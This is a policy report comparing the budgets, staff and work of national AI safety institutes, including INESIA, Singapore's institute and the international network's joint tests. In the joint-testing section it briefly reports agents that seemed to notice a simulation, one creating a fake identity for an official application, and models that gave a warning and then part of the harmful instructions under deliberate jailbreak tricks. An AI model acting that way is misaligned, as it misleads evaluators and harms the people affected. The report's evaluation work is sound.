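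The centre's partnerships also cover much more than AI safety. Its website features a joint laboratory between NTU and Mastercard for digital trust and cybersecurity, and a five-year one with the payments company Ant International for privacy. The work with Ant includes zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. The centre also supports doctoral students, at least two of them on scholarships that run from 2022 to 2026 and started well before anyone called the centre a safety institute.

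The S$50 million grant averages S$10 million a year if it lasts five years, but that is not the institute's annual budget. The five years are an assumption, because neither the centre nor the institute states on its website how long the grant lasts. If the assumption is right, about a third of the period had passed before the designation in May 2024. The remaining money also has to cover the sandbox, the industry projects and the training.

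The centre's split of spending between its four research areas does not seem to be public. If it divided the whole S$10 million equally among them, the area that includes AI would get S$2.5 million a year, or less after other expenses. The real amount could be higher, because the centre may have shifted money towards AI safety after 2024 and some privacy research is also useful for AI safety.

The grant also leaves out part of the institute's work. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* page calls IMDA the institute's "overall government agency". IMDA develops policy, deals with foreign institutes and shares the technical work with the centre, and it presumably pays its own employees for this. The S$50 million is therefore too broad in one respect and too narrow in another. A proper estimate would need figures from both IMDA and the centre.

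The number of staff is not public either. The 100 people in the centre's plans are those it aims to train, and many of them will probably go on to work for companies or other universities.

### What happens when the grant ends?

A five-year grant would run out at the end of September 2027. The government does not seem to have announced a successor.

One possible source of funding is the S$1 billion Singapore plans to spend on public AI research between 2025 and 2030. Lee (2026) reports in *Singapore to invest $1 billion over 5 years to boost AI public research* that the money comes from national research plans administered by the National Research Foundation. It will fund fundamental research, applied research and training. For the fundamental research, the government will set up a small number of large research centres in public institutions. One of their four priorities is responsible AI,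 which includes designing systems that people can't easily misuse to produce harmful content.

The Digital Trust Centre looks like a natural candidate to host one of these centres, but Lee does not name any hosts or specify a share of the money for the safety institute. Responsible AI will not necessarily get a quarter of the S$1 billion, because the four priorities apply only to the fundamental research and the government has not promised to treat them equally. The new centres also have a different purpose from a safety institute. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, wants them to work on difficult, long-term questions and share their discoveries openly. A safety institute needs some researchers like that, but it also needs people who can test models in the year they are released.

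### What Singapore's institute has done

Much of the institute's work is on testing methods, and it has helped to lead the Network's joint tests. It specialises in languages other than English and in cultural differences, such as remarks that are harmless in one country but insulting in another.

It worked with Japan's institute to translate safety benchmarks that had been specific to one country, and with Canada's to study "LLM judges", language models that score the answers of other models. Testers use these judges because nobody has time to read many thousands of answers. But if a judge scores more strictly in one language than in another, a model can look safer or more dangerous than it is.

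The institute also tests AI agents. With the Korean institute, it examined whether agents leak data during routine tasks. Even without an attacker, for example, an agent preparing one customer's invoice might include another customer's details. For the Network's multilingual tests of agents, the institute used Moonshot, its own open-source evaluation tool.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute has also held workshops and red-teaming challenges with partners in South-East Asia and the wider Asia-Pacific region to teach testing skills and show how risks appear in different languages and situations. Such events can save a small institute money, because participants bring language skills that it would otherwise have to hire. The institute's other studies examine how AI affects people, such as through emotional dependence and "cognitive offloading", the habit of leaving one's thinking to a machine.

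This work partly settles the doubt that Araujo and colleagues had about the centre's new title in 2024. The institute now has a recognisable testing programme, on subjects well beyond the centre's original tasks. But the programme suits modest resources, because translating test questions and comparing judges takes language skills and some computing power. In the overview of its work, the institute mentions no more demanding tests, such as whether an unreleased model could help someone build a biological weapon.

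The centre's close link to IMDA means test results can go straight to the people who write Singapore's AI policy. But IMDA is also responsible for developing the digital economy, and it co-funds the centre, which raises the same question of independence as at the Korean institute.

### How INESIA is put together

INESIA is even less of a separate organisation than Singapore's institute. The French government gave it the task of bringing existing bodies together without creating a new legal structure, according to the announcement reproduced in Decideo's *Le Gouvernement annonce la création de l'Institut national pour l'évaluation*. It therefore has no legal status and mostly gives advice (LeMagIT, *INESIA*, 2025). Its contracts and hires presumably have to go through one of the bodies behind it.

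| Member | Field | Projects for 2026–2027 include |
|---|---|---|
| ANSSI | Cybersecurity | Security of AI products (lead); detectors of AI-generated content |
| Inria | Computer science research | Security of AI products |
| LNE | Measurement and testing | Security of AI products |
| PEReN | Analysis of digital platforms | Detectors of AI-generated content |

The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) and the Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE) lead INESIA. Both already had links to its members. ANSSI is part of the SGDSN, and the DGE manages PEReN's administration and finances.

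Two of the members, LNE and Inria, had already signed an agreement in spring 2024 on a joint programme to evaluate AI, which was to develop tests and the infrastructure to run them. LNE had worked on measuring AI for more than 15 years by then, and by February 2025 it had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotics systems.

A federation was also quick to set up, which mattered because France was late. It had signed the Seoul declaration on AI safety in May 2024, along with nine other countries and the EU. That July, it was one of four signatories without a comparable body, and it still had none when the Network first met in November. The government launched INESIA ten days before it hosted the Paris AI summit. LeMagIT described the institute as partly a way to represent France abroad, and called its role less crucial than the government's publicity implied.

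### The €36 million from France 2030

The only public sum for INESIA appears in the Cour des comptes' *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), the auditors' review of French AI policy. The sum is one of seven items in a France 2030 package for embedded, energy-saving and trustworthy AI. By 30 June 2025, the state had committed all the money for the other six items but none of the money for INESIA.

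| Item | Programmed, € million | Committed | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and security of models (INESIA) | 36.0 | 0 | 0 |
| The other six items | 185.0 | 185.0 | 95.3 |
| Total | 221.0 | 185.0 | 95.3 |

France 2030 usually pays through an "operator", an organisation such as the public investment bank Bpifrance that runs a scheme and distributes its money. The SGDSN and the DGE were in charge of steering INESIA's item, but it had no operator yet.

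The delay was not unusual, since INESIA was only five months old at that point. For the other items, one to 20 months passed between the first announcement and the first commitment. Spending was slow throughout the second phase of the national AI strategy (2023 to 2025), and the state had used only 35% of that phase's €1.1 billion by mid-2025.

Programmed money can still be cut, more easily when no contracts have been signed to commit it. The second phase ended up with about a third less than the government had first announced. When the government revised the strategy's budget in 2023, for instance, it cut planned funding for a scheme to help smaller companies adopt AI from €25 million to €10 million.

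In November 2025 the Cour des comptes listed INESIA among the initiatives the state had yet to put into practice. There seems to be no later figure for money committed or paid. It is also unclear how many years the €36 million should cover, so an annual budget can't be calculated from it.

### Is there anything for INESIA in the 2026 budget?

The SGDSN gets its money from the budget of the prime minister's services. The French government's 2026 budget annex divides the relevant programme into nine "actions", none of which is for INESIA. The closest match is the action for coordinating security and defence, with €431 million in payment credits. The Sénat's *L'essentiel sur… le projet de loi de finances pour 2026* (2025) reviews the same budget figures.

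That sum could include a small amount for INESIA. But the action also pays for ANSSI to protect government networks and do other security work unrelated to evaluating AI models. Counting all of it as INESIA's would wrongly make the institute look far better funded than any other in the Network. The DGE's spending comes under the economy ministry, so any money it gives INESIA could also be part of a larger total.

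The same budget plans 18 more full-time equivalents for the SGDSN. The Sénat links the increase to cybersecurity and foreign interference. Three of the posts are for Viginum, the service that detects foreign manipulation of online debate, and the Sénat does not assign any to INESIA. A second Sénat opinion, on security and defence spending, also links the SGDSN's extra money to the goal of stronger cyber resilience. To pay for the 18 posts, the government planned to cut 25 elsewhere in the programme.

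The senators briefly cite INESIA as an example of a promising initiative, in a passage that otherwise criticises how little the state planned to invest in AI. They do not give an amount for INESIA.

INESIA's number of staff is not public, and there seems to be no count of how many of its members' employees work on its projects or for how much of their time. The members' combined payrolls would not be a useful estimate, because much of ANSSI's and Inria's work is unrelated to INESIA.

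### Eleven projects for two years

The members worked on AI evaluation in 2025 but had no shared plan. About a year after the launch, INESIA presented a programme of eleven projects for 2026 and 2027, which LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l'IA* (2026) describes. Four of them support regulation:

- evaluation tools for the national regulators, at least 16 of them, that enforce the AI Act in France
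- quarterly meetings at which the DGE tells members how the Act is being applied
- an open-source library for checking how well detectors recognise AI-generated text, images, sound and video
- SEPIA, a project on the cybersecurity of AI products

SEPIA is the most developed of these because ANSSI has led it since 2025. The team is compiling known attacks on AI systems and the defences against them. It will then design evaluations and penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a product, for outside auditors to carry out. If that works, companies could get their AI products tested without ANSSI having to examine each one.

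Even the quarterly meetings count as one of the eleven projects, so the total is a poor measure of how much work INESIA has taken on.

Three more projects concern systemic risks, AI agents and France's place in the Network. The work on systemic risks should give the state its own view of the dangers. LeMagIT notes that outsiders generally have to rely on what companies report about their own models when it comes to cyberattacks and nuclear, biological and chemical threats. INESIA's members plan to identify the most relevant research, assess ways to reduce the risks and build test datasets. They will take the same approach to agents.

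The remaining four projects belong to a third theme and a cross-cutting theme. The third theme is probably the performance and reliability of models, because that is the only mission in the launch announcement that the first two themes do not cover.

The tools for regulators could be the most useful part, because French regulators are also short of staff. The data protection authority, CNIL, estimated that it needed 15 more posts in 2026, partly for its duties under the AI Act, but the budget bill included none. A shared set of tests would save each authority from developing its own, but authorities would still need staff to run the tests and act on the results.

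### What has INESIA achieved so far?

INESIA's results are hard to separate from those of its members. For example, Inria led the development of a public ranking of language models for French language and culture, and formed a partnership with Viginum in March 2025. Both are relevant to INESIA's mission, but the Cour des comptes attributes them to Inria. LNE carried out almost all of its 1,500 evaluations before INESIA existed. SEPIA is the clearest case of members working on a common project, though it too has one member in charge.

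INESIA has given other countries' institutes a French partner to work with. In a declaration on 17 July 2026, the French and German governments agreed to closer cooperation between their bodies for evaluating advanced models, including INESIA and the German AI Safety and Security Institute. They also want to strengthen the expertise of the EU AI Office. The declaration did not specify any projects or money, according to Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026). The article mistakenly calls INESIA a "future" institute almost 18 months after its launch, which suggests that the institute had received little notice.

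Access to models is a problem here too. Inria's head, Bruno Sportisse, told a press conference in late 2026 that proper evaluation would remain impossible if developers refused to share information such as their models' weights, the numerical values that a model learns in training (Alliancy, *Bruno Sportisse : "L'Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau dans l'urgence"*). He wants France to develop its own tests, good enough that companies want to discuss the results. This is a plausible way for a body without legal powers to gain influence, but it requires excellent specialists with time for the work.

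### Is it better to reuse existing teams?

The main arguments for using existing bodies are that it saves time and draws on expertise they already have. Singapore designated an existing body as its institute, and France opened INESIA without first creating a public body, finding a building or recruiting a laboratory's worth of staff. A new institute would have needed years to match LNE's record in testing. Even LeMagIT, which was sceptical of the government's claims, found the French arrangement logical, although it also thought the arrangement reflected the many layers of French administration.

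Forming an institute from existing bodies also takes little new money, though it is less clear that the total cost is low. If an ANSSI engineer spends half of the year on SEPIA, the state pays half a salary for AI evaluation and loses half a year of that engineer's time for other work.

Without protected money, a director with too few people will tend to put legal obligations before a voluntary joint programme. In 2026, ANSSI had to take on new duties under several EU cybersecurity laws alongside SEPIA. A budget of INESIA's own would let it pay members for an agreed amount of work, and the €36 million could serve that purpose once someone is in charge of spending it. The Cour des comptes similarly argues that, in AI research generally, universities and research institutes need funding they can plan around for several years rather than a series of calls for projects.

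The other weak point is unclear responsibility. The auditors found the governance of the national AI strategy complex, and INESIA, with two heads and four members, is a small example. Naming a lead for a project, as with ANSSI and SEPIA, solves part of the problem. It is less clear who would answer for a missed deadline on a shared project, or who would decide whether to publish a result that the SGDSN considered sensitive and the DGE considered useful to companies.

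Singapore has a simpler version of the same model. One agency is in charge overall, one centre leads the research, and the centre already had a grant when it took on the new role. That probably helped the institute begin joint tests without waiting for new money, whereas INESIA's joint tests still had no operator five months after INESIA's launch. But Singapore's institute is no better protected than INESIA in the long run unless the government replaces the grant. While the institute's costs remain mixed with those of the centre's other work, outsiders cannot tell whether spending on AI safety is rising or falling.

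## What came of the international network's funding pledges?

The six bodies also work together in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. When it launched in November 2024, six funders announced separate commitments totaling more than $11 million for research on synthetic content (text, images, sound or video made by AI). Of the five countries and the EU, only South Korea promised any of this money. It is still unclear how much the funders paid. The Network's best-known work, three rounds of joint tests, dealt with other subjects, so the members presumably paid for it from their own budgets.

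### Ten members and five meetings

Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched the Network at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The founding statement set no specific goals and only listed things that members "may" do together, such as coordinating research or exchanging tests, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a think tank paper written before the first meeting. Germany and Italy had signed the statement and were possible members, but in September the US government announced that Kenya would be the last founding member. The other nine founding members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

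The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. They agreed to cooperate on research, good testing practice, common ways to interpret test results, and including more countries. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute's annual report, they have since met in Paris, Vancouver, San Diego and India, most recently in February 2026. All four later meetings took place alongside an AI summit or a large research conference, which probably reduced travel for the smaller institutes.

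At the San Diego meeting in December 2025, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, placed the change in a wider trend, as the British and American institutes had already replaced "safety" in their own names. The British government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributed the new name to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

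The United States is still a member and hosted the San Diego meeting, but it describes its purpose in more national terms than Britain does. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute, wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that participation should promote practices that "reflect American values" and counter authoritarian influence.

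### What makes up the $11 million?

The list of pledges comes from the launch fact sheet, NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*.

| Funder | US$ million | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, through the aid agency USAID | 3.8 | One financial year | Safe and responsible AI in partner countries, including research on synthetic content |
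| Knight Foundation | 3.0 | Not given | Scholarship in line with the Network's research agenda |
| South Korea | 1.8 a year | Four years | Detecting, preventing and reducing the risks of synthetic content |
| Australia, through the science agency CSIRO | 1.42 a year | No end date | Identifying and reducing the risks of synthetic content |
| AI Safety Fund | 1.0 | Not given | Safeguards in AI models and systems |
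| Omidyar Network | 0.25 | 2025 | Support for the research agenda |

These amounts add up to $11.27 million if only one year of the Korean and Australian money is counted, and $16.67 million with all four Korean years. If Australia also kept paying for four years, the total would be $20.93 million. The official figure of "more than $11 million" is therefore conservative. It adds single years of some pledges to the whole of others, so it is neither an annual budget nor a full total.

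In another respect the figure is too high, because synthetic content was only one of the subjects the USAID money could support. That money was for training, research and the use of AI in countries that received American aid. Without it, the one-year total falls to $7.47 million. The AI Safety Fund's $1 million also had a fairly broad purpose, since safeguards can reduce many risks besides deepfakes.

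Each funder kept its own contribution instead of paying it into a common fund, and could choose its own projects. Researchers therefore could not apply to the Network for grants. The fact sheet does not mention a central budget for the Network.

Governments promised $7.02 million of the one-year total, or 62%, and three private funders promised the rest. The European Union, Canada, Japan, Singapore and France announced no money for the subject at the launch, though they may still have spent some on it. Some of the announced money may not be new. According to the fact sheet, CSIRO "is investing" its annual sum, which could describe research that the agency was already paying for.

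### What happened to each pledge?

The fact sheet, which NIST last updated in February 2025, shows what the funders promised but not what they paid. Only the funders' own accounts and grant lists can show what they paid, so this report doesn't list any of the six pledges as spent or cancelled. The terms of the pledges do show which were most at risk and how much could have been due by now.

The American pledge was the most at risk. USAID had set aside the $3.8 million for the financial year that ended in September 2025, and the US government dismantled the agency during that year. The funding may well have been cancelled as a result, but some of it could have been paid out earlier or passed to another department. Confirming what happened would require the records of the individual awards.

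If South Korea started paying its $7.2 million pledge in 2025, the pledge cannot be complete yet, because the last of the four annual payments would fall in 2028. In that case, at most $3.6 million would have been due by the end of 2026. The money was to go through the Korean institute's programme. At about 2.4 billion won a year, it would equal roughly a fifth of the institute's 2025 research programme, though it may not be part of that programme.

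Australia's pledge is hard to check for a different reason. CSIRO does its own research, so the money may appear as salaries and equipment inside the agency instead of as grants to named projects. Its data science unit, Data61, later helped with one of the Network's joint tests, but that test was about AI agents, so it is not evidence that CSIRO spent the synthetic content money.

The private pledges were worded loosely. The Knight Foundation promised to support scholarship "aligned with" the research agenda, which could include grants it would have made anyway. The AI Safety Fund brings together leading AI developers and philanthropic donors, so part of its money may come from companies whose products the research would examine. The Omidyar Network's contribution was the smallest of the three, but its timing is the easiest to check because the foundation tied it to 2025.

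### The research agenda

When the funders made their pledges, the Network had only outlined the agenda they were responding to. The finished version came out eight months later, at the Vancouver meeting in July 2025. Australia and Canada led the work, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

The final text, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Research Agenda on Risks from Synthetic Content*, names nine members as supporters. The only member missing is the United States, which had made the largest one-year pledge to fund this research and whose representatives attended the Vancouver meeting. The agenda gives no reason for the omission.

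The members chose four areas for research:

- safeguards that stop AI models from producing harmful content, such as sexual images of people without their consent
- tests of existing ways to show where content comes from, such as watermarks and metadata
- the spread of synthetic content and its effects on public trust
- new or better methods for tracing and detecting it

Some of the questions are specific. Existing text watermarks, for example, do not survive translation, so someone could remove one by translating the text. Early research also suggests that detection tools are more likely to flag essays by people who learned English as a second language. The members concluded that no single technique could reliably protect against unidentified synthetic content.

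The agenda is not binding, and each member still sets its own priorities, but some of their work fits it. Canada has funded a research network on AI-generated content in the justice system, and France plans an open-source library for checking detectors. Neither country had pledged money at the launch, so the list of pledges does not reliably show which members work on the subject.

### Three rounds of joint tests

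The tests were mainly a way to find out how institutes in different countries can examine the same model and get comparable results.

| Published | Models | Languages | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 in one part | Academic knowledge, invented facts, multilingual ability |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in the multilingual part | 10 | Safeguards in different languages; cybersecurity |
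| July 2025 | Unnamed models acting as agents | 9 in one part | Data leaks and fraud; cybersecurity |

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first test, a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. One part tested for "closed-domain hallucinations", in which a model adds facts that are not in the text it was given. The main lesson was that small differences in method, or in how testers optimise a model, can change the result. The model also did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, according to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*

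The multilingual part of the second test was much larger. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes started with 699 English prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. They translated these into nine languages, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. Singapore's institute ran them on both models. A third model then rated each answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and people who knew the language checked the ratings.

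Safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, typically by no more than 10 to 15%. They worked best against requests to violate intellectual property and worst against deliberate tricks. In several languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, a model sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions. These results are only early indications, because the institutes ran the tests once per language and had few people to check the answers.

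The third test moved from chatbots to agents. Singapore led the part on data leaks and fraud, in which the institutes gave two models 158 tasks, half on each risk. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were harmless but contained a trap. For instance, an agent might have to post a list of tweets, one of which included a password. To pass, it had to leave out the password or ask the user what to do.

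Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that one model was safer than the other in every language, but they found no consistent pattern between languages. The agents also failed to complete about 30% of the harmless tasks in English, which made it harder to tell an unsafe agent from an incompetent one. A few agents seemed to notice that they were in a simulation. One created a fake identity for an official application while advising the user to act responsibly in real life.

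Britain led the cybersecurity part, and the EU AI Office and Australia also ran tests. They used two collections of hacking exercises, with 119 tasks in all, and had each of two models try every task ten times, for a total of 2,380 attempts before any changes to the settings. The institutes then varied the agents' instructions, their tools and the "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is. Most of these changes had little effect on the success rate. The choice of exercises affected it most, and a higher temperature made one of the models worse.

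For institutes with few staff, the most important result may be the automated judges' error rate. In the second test, the judge disagreed with human reviewers more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, and almost 19% of the time in Japanese. In the part of the third test on leaks and fraud, the two judges disagreed with people in 15 to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. They also tended to be too lenient. At these error rates, an institute still needs people who speak the language and understand the task.

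### Who did the work?

Adan and colleagues compared the documented role of every member in the three tests. The following table covers the six bodies in the second and third tests. It also gives the number of credited authors from each body on the two detailed reports. Adan and colleagues estimated these numbers from the order of the names. The first count covers only the multilingual part of the second test.

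| Body | Second test | Third test | Authors, second and third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led the multilingual part and ran all its tests | Led the part on leaks and fraud | 12, 12 |
| South Korea | Checked Korean answers | Ran its own variations | 7, 7 |
| Canada | Checked Cantonese and Farsi answers | Checked Farsi answers; analysed cybersecurity results | 4, 9 |
| France | Supplied a cybersecurity test; checked French answers | Added tasks and ran its own variations | 3, 6 |
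| Japan | Helped lead the multilingual part and ran its own tests | Checked Japanese answers | 5, 3 |
| EU AI Office | Took part in discussions | Ran cybersecurity tests | 0, 4 |

Singapore and France do not seem to publish staff numbers for their institutes, so the author counts are useful. At least 12 people worked on each of Singapore's tests, and at least six on France's share of the third. Author counts can differ from staff counts because an author may have spent only a week on the project or may work for a partner organisation. Australia had 14 authors on the third report, the most of any member, and its contributors came from CSIRO, a university, a security company and other outside bodies.

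The EU AI Office had a bigger role in the third test than in the second. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) lists it as one of only three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. Its four authors were few for an office of its size, but its safety unit was still recruiting.

Canada and Kenya are the only members with no documented run of a model in any of the three tests. Canadian researchers instead contributed languages and analysis, which fits an institute that mostly pays for outside research. Japan ran its own tests in the second round but has no documented run in the third.

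Adan and colleagues argue that a country can contribute to a test without being able to carry one out. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third test, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. The reports don't show whether Kenya could later repeat the test on a new model. They don't show whether Canada could either, and Canada is much richer, so money alone does not explain the division of work.

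This argument has limits, because the reports may leave out some of what the smaller partners did, and an institute may prefer to let someone else run the models. A network also exists partly to share work, so that ten institutes don't waste effort building the same platform. But the arrangement becomes a weakness if a partner that runs the tests loses interest. The United States helped lead the pilot, had only a minor part in the second test, and did not take part in the third.

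Adan and colleagues found that the Network had published no fourth test by October 2026. In February 2026 it released a list of points its members agreed on, such as setting a clear objective for each test and reporting methods so that others can repeat it. The list, in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, also includes unsettled questions, such as what testers should prioritize when money, people and time are limited. That is probably the most pressing question for the smaller institutes. As coordinator, Britain planned to publish more detailed guidance later in 2026.

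### Money outside the Network

Some members of the Network, including Canada, have since put money into the Alignment Project, a British fund for alignment research that is separate from the Network. It started in July 2025 with over £15 million, and another £12 million has brought the total to £27 million, more than twice the 2024 pledges even by the official count. The UK AI Security Institute has announced the first 60 grants.

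The Alignment Project lists the Canadian and Australian institutes, OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and several foundations among the programme's backers. The programme has a different subject and only some Network members contribute to it, so its money should not count towards the synthetic content pledges.

Canada's C$1 million share went to four Canadian projects, each eligible for up to C$165,000 a year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). If all four received the maximum, they would use C$660,000 a year, and the money would last about 18 months.

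## How do the bodies compare when their figures are put on one basis?

An annual sum is public for only three of the six bodies: about €41 million for Japan's institute, €6 million for Canada's and €5 million for South Korea's. These sums cover different things, and Japan's is one-off money. Britain's AI Security Institute has about €77 million a year and its American counterpart about €9 million. Money and staff limit how many advanced models a body can test, but they are a poor guide to what kind of work it does.

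### Converting the money

The euro amounts assume a round rate of $1.15 to the euro for late October 2026. Other currencies are first converted to dollars. The pound rate comes from Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which put £120 million at $161 million in October 2026. The Canadian dollar rate comes from CSIS, which put Canada's C$50 million at about US$36 million in 2024. The yen and won rates come from Japan's Cabinet Office and The Korea Times.

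| Currency | Per US dollar | Per euro | Date of the dollar rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pound | 0.745 | 0.857 | October 2026 |
| Canadian dollar | 1.39 | 1.60 | Late 2024 |
| Yen | 150 | 172.5 | April 2026 |
| Won | 1,320 | 1,518 | December 2026 |

The exchange rates are from different dates, and the Canadian rate is two years old. But a 10% error in any one rate would not change the order of the budgets, and an error in the assumed euro rate would change all the budgets by the same proportion.

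Japan's institute is a good example of a conversion because its published sum is not annual:

1. The ¥8.8 billion is for a project that runs from January 2026 to March 2027, or 15 months.
2. Dividing by 15 gives ¥587 million a month, and multiplying by 12 gives ¥7.04 billion a year.
3. At ¥150 to the dollar, that is $46.9 million.
4. At $1.15 to the euro, it is €40.8 million.

Without the second step, the result would be €51 million, which is a quarter too high. The calculation assumes even spending over the 15 months, which is unlikely because the project has to sign contracts first. The result is also a poor guide to a normal year, since the previous supplementary budget provided only ¥380 million (€2.2 million).

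### The six bodies and two yardsticks

An empty cell means that there seems to be no reliable public figure.

| Body | Latest staff figure | Money per year | € million | What the money covers | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 145 in post, July 2026 | | | | High for staff |
| Canada | | C$10 million | 6.3 | Average of the first C$50 million, over half of it for CIFAR | High for the total, medium for the average |
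| Japan | 31 in post, some with a second post, April 2026 | ¥7.0 billion | 41 | One-off money, partly for research at AIST | High for staff, low for money |
| South Korea | 21 in post, first half of 2025 | 7.2 billion won | 4.7 | Running costs in 2025, without the research programme | Medium, but out of date |
| Singapore | | | | | |
| France | | | | | |
| *Britain* | Over 100 technical staff, July 2026 | £66 million | 77 | The institute's annual funding | High |
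| *United States* | About 60, March 2026 | $10–11 million | 9–10 | The centre's annual allocation | High for money, low for staff |

The EU AI Office would probably rank high if the Commission published a total budget for it. Its payroll alone is an estimated €15 million to €27 million a year, more than the entire budget of either the Canadian or the Korean institute.

Entering the Digital Trust Centre's assumed average of S$10 million a year in Singapore's cell would be misleading, because that money also pays for unrelated work. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted the same £120 million to S$205.2 million, and at that rate the average is €6.8 million, which would put Singapore just above Canada. France's €36 million has no stated period, so an annual average can't be calculated.

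South Korea has more money than Canada, whether research grants are counted for both countries or for neither. The table suggests the opposite because only the Canadian figure includes them. With its research programme included, South Korea's total rises to €12.4 million, about twice Canada's. Without CIFAR's share, Canada's total falls to €2.9 million, well below South Korea's running costs.

In late 2024, CSIS found that the budgets of the Network's members were around $10 million, with Britain a clear exception, and that the more established institutes had 20 to 30 staff. It considered this similarity a strong foundation for cooperation. The members are less alike now, mainly because some have grown much faster than others.

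### The British and American budgets

The UK AI Security Institute gives its funding as £66 million per financial year, which probably leaves out most of the value of its priority access to publicly funded supercomputers. In June 2025, Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported the institute's share of a multi-year government spending settlement as £240 million. That would last a little over three and a half years at £66 million a year, so the two figures probably describe much of the same money. Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* mentions them side by side, and a reader could easily add them together.

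In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute but did not specify over how many years. The institute's annual figure would rise to £96 million if the money were spread over four years, or to £126 million if it were spread over two.

Britain's staff figure also depends on who is counted. In its annual report, the department that houses the institute put the institute's technical staff at more than 100 (DSIT, 2026). Estimates of the total staff range from about 200 to about 250, and the higher estimate is older.

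Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American body, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the 2026 financial year, according to Federal Budget IQ. The centre had received the same amount in each of the two previous years, FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports. But NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts the centre's existing base at $11 million.

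For 2027, the government asked Congress for much more. The submission gives the new total as $27 million, while the slides in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) give $28 million. The difference seems to come from how inflation is counted. NIST's whole AI budget would rise by $17 million. In the submission, $0.9 million of that is an adjustment for rising costs and $16.1 million is new money for the centre, while the slides appear to count the full $17 million as the centre's.

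The table omits the increase because it was only a request. In November 2026, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) still put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year. By then the government had renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Press comparisons of the American and British budgets differ. The Associated Press put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, which is close to the result at the exchange rates used here. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the British institute's funding at "almost six times" the American one's in July 2026, without showing the calculation. Dividing 66 by 11 happens to give six, but that would compare pounds with dollars.

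### How counting changes a ranking

In March 2026 the Japan AI Safety Institute compared its staff of about 30 with about 60 at the American centre, 200 at the British institute and 60 at the EU AI Office. It was arguing that it is small, which is true on any count, but the EU AI Office's place in the ranking is much less certain.

| What is counted at the EU AI Office | Staff | Place among the four |
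|---|---|---|
| The whole Office | Over 140 | Second |
| The safety and compliance units | 72 | Second |
| Unexplained figure in the Japanese comparison | About 60 | Level with the United States |
| The safety unit | Over 40 | Third |

The first and last figures come from Commissioner Virkkunen's reply to Parliament, which Agence Europe reported. None of the Commission's counts comes to 60, and the Japanese institute gave no source for the number. It may be an older estimate, or one that includes planned posts. CSIS heard in 2024 that the safety unit would probably have about 50 staff.

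The safety unit is the best match for comparing who can test models, since the other three bodies have no law to enforce. The right figure for comparing whole organisations is over 140, and the figure of 60 is unsuitable for either comparison.

The American figure also has a problem. The 34 posts that NIST wants to add have an average salary of about $146,000, or about $199,000 with benefits of roughly 37%. At that rate, 60 people would cost almost $12 million, more than the centre's allocation. Some of the 60 may be on other payrolls, or current staff may earn less than the planned recruits. A Korean newspaper's count of 34 American evaluators fits the budget better, although it may leave out managers and policy staff.

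The 34 posts also count as only 25 full-time equivalents in 2027, because NIST assumes it will lose a quarter of the working time before the posts are filled.

### Do resources explain the work?

The bodies' main tasks need quite different things.

| Work | Main examples | What it depends on most |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing law | EU AI Office | Legal powers, then staff |
| Testing frontier models | Britain, the United States, and on a smaller scale South Korea | Specialists, computing and access to models |
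| Funding research | Canada | Money and a partner to distribute it |
| Writing guidance and standards | Japan | A few experienced people and contacts with industry |

Enforcement is the clearest example of work that takes legal powers as well as money. The EU AI Office sent information requests to more than 30 companies within a month of gaining its powers. Japan's institute plans to double its staff, but companies would still be free to ignore a similar request from it. The Office's staff numbers start to matter when it has to review the companies' answers.

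For testing, comparing Japan with South Korea is more useful than a comparison with Britain. Both institutes are small. Japan's had 31 staff and South Korea's had 21 in the latest full counts, and Japan's has recently had far more money. Yet the Korean institute is further ahead in testing models itself, probably because it hired people for testing and had the support of a state laboratory, while Japan's borrows much of its expertise.

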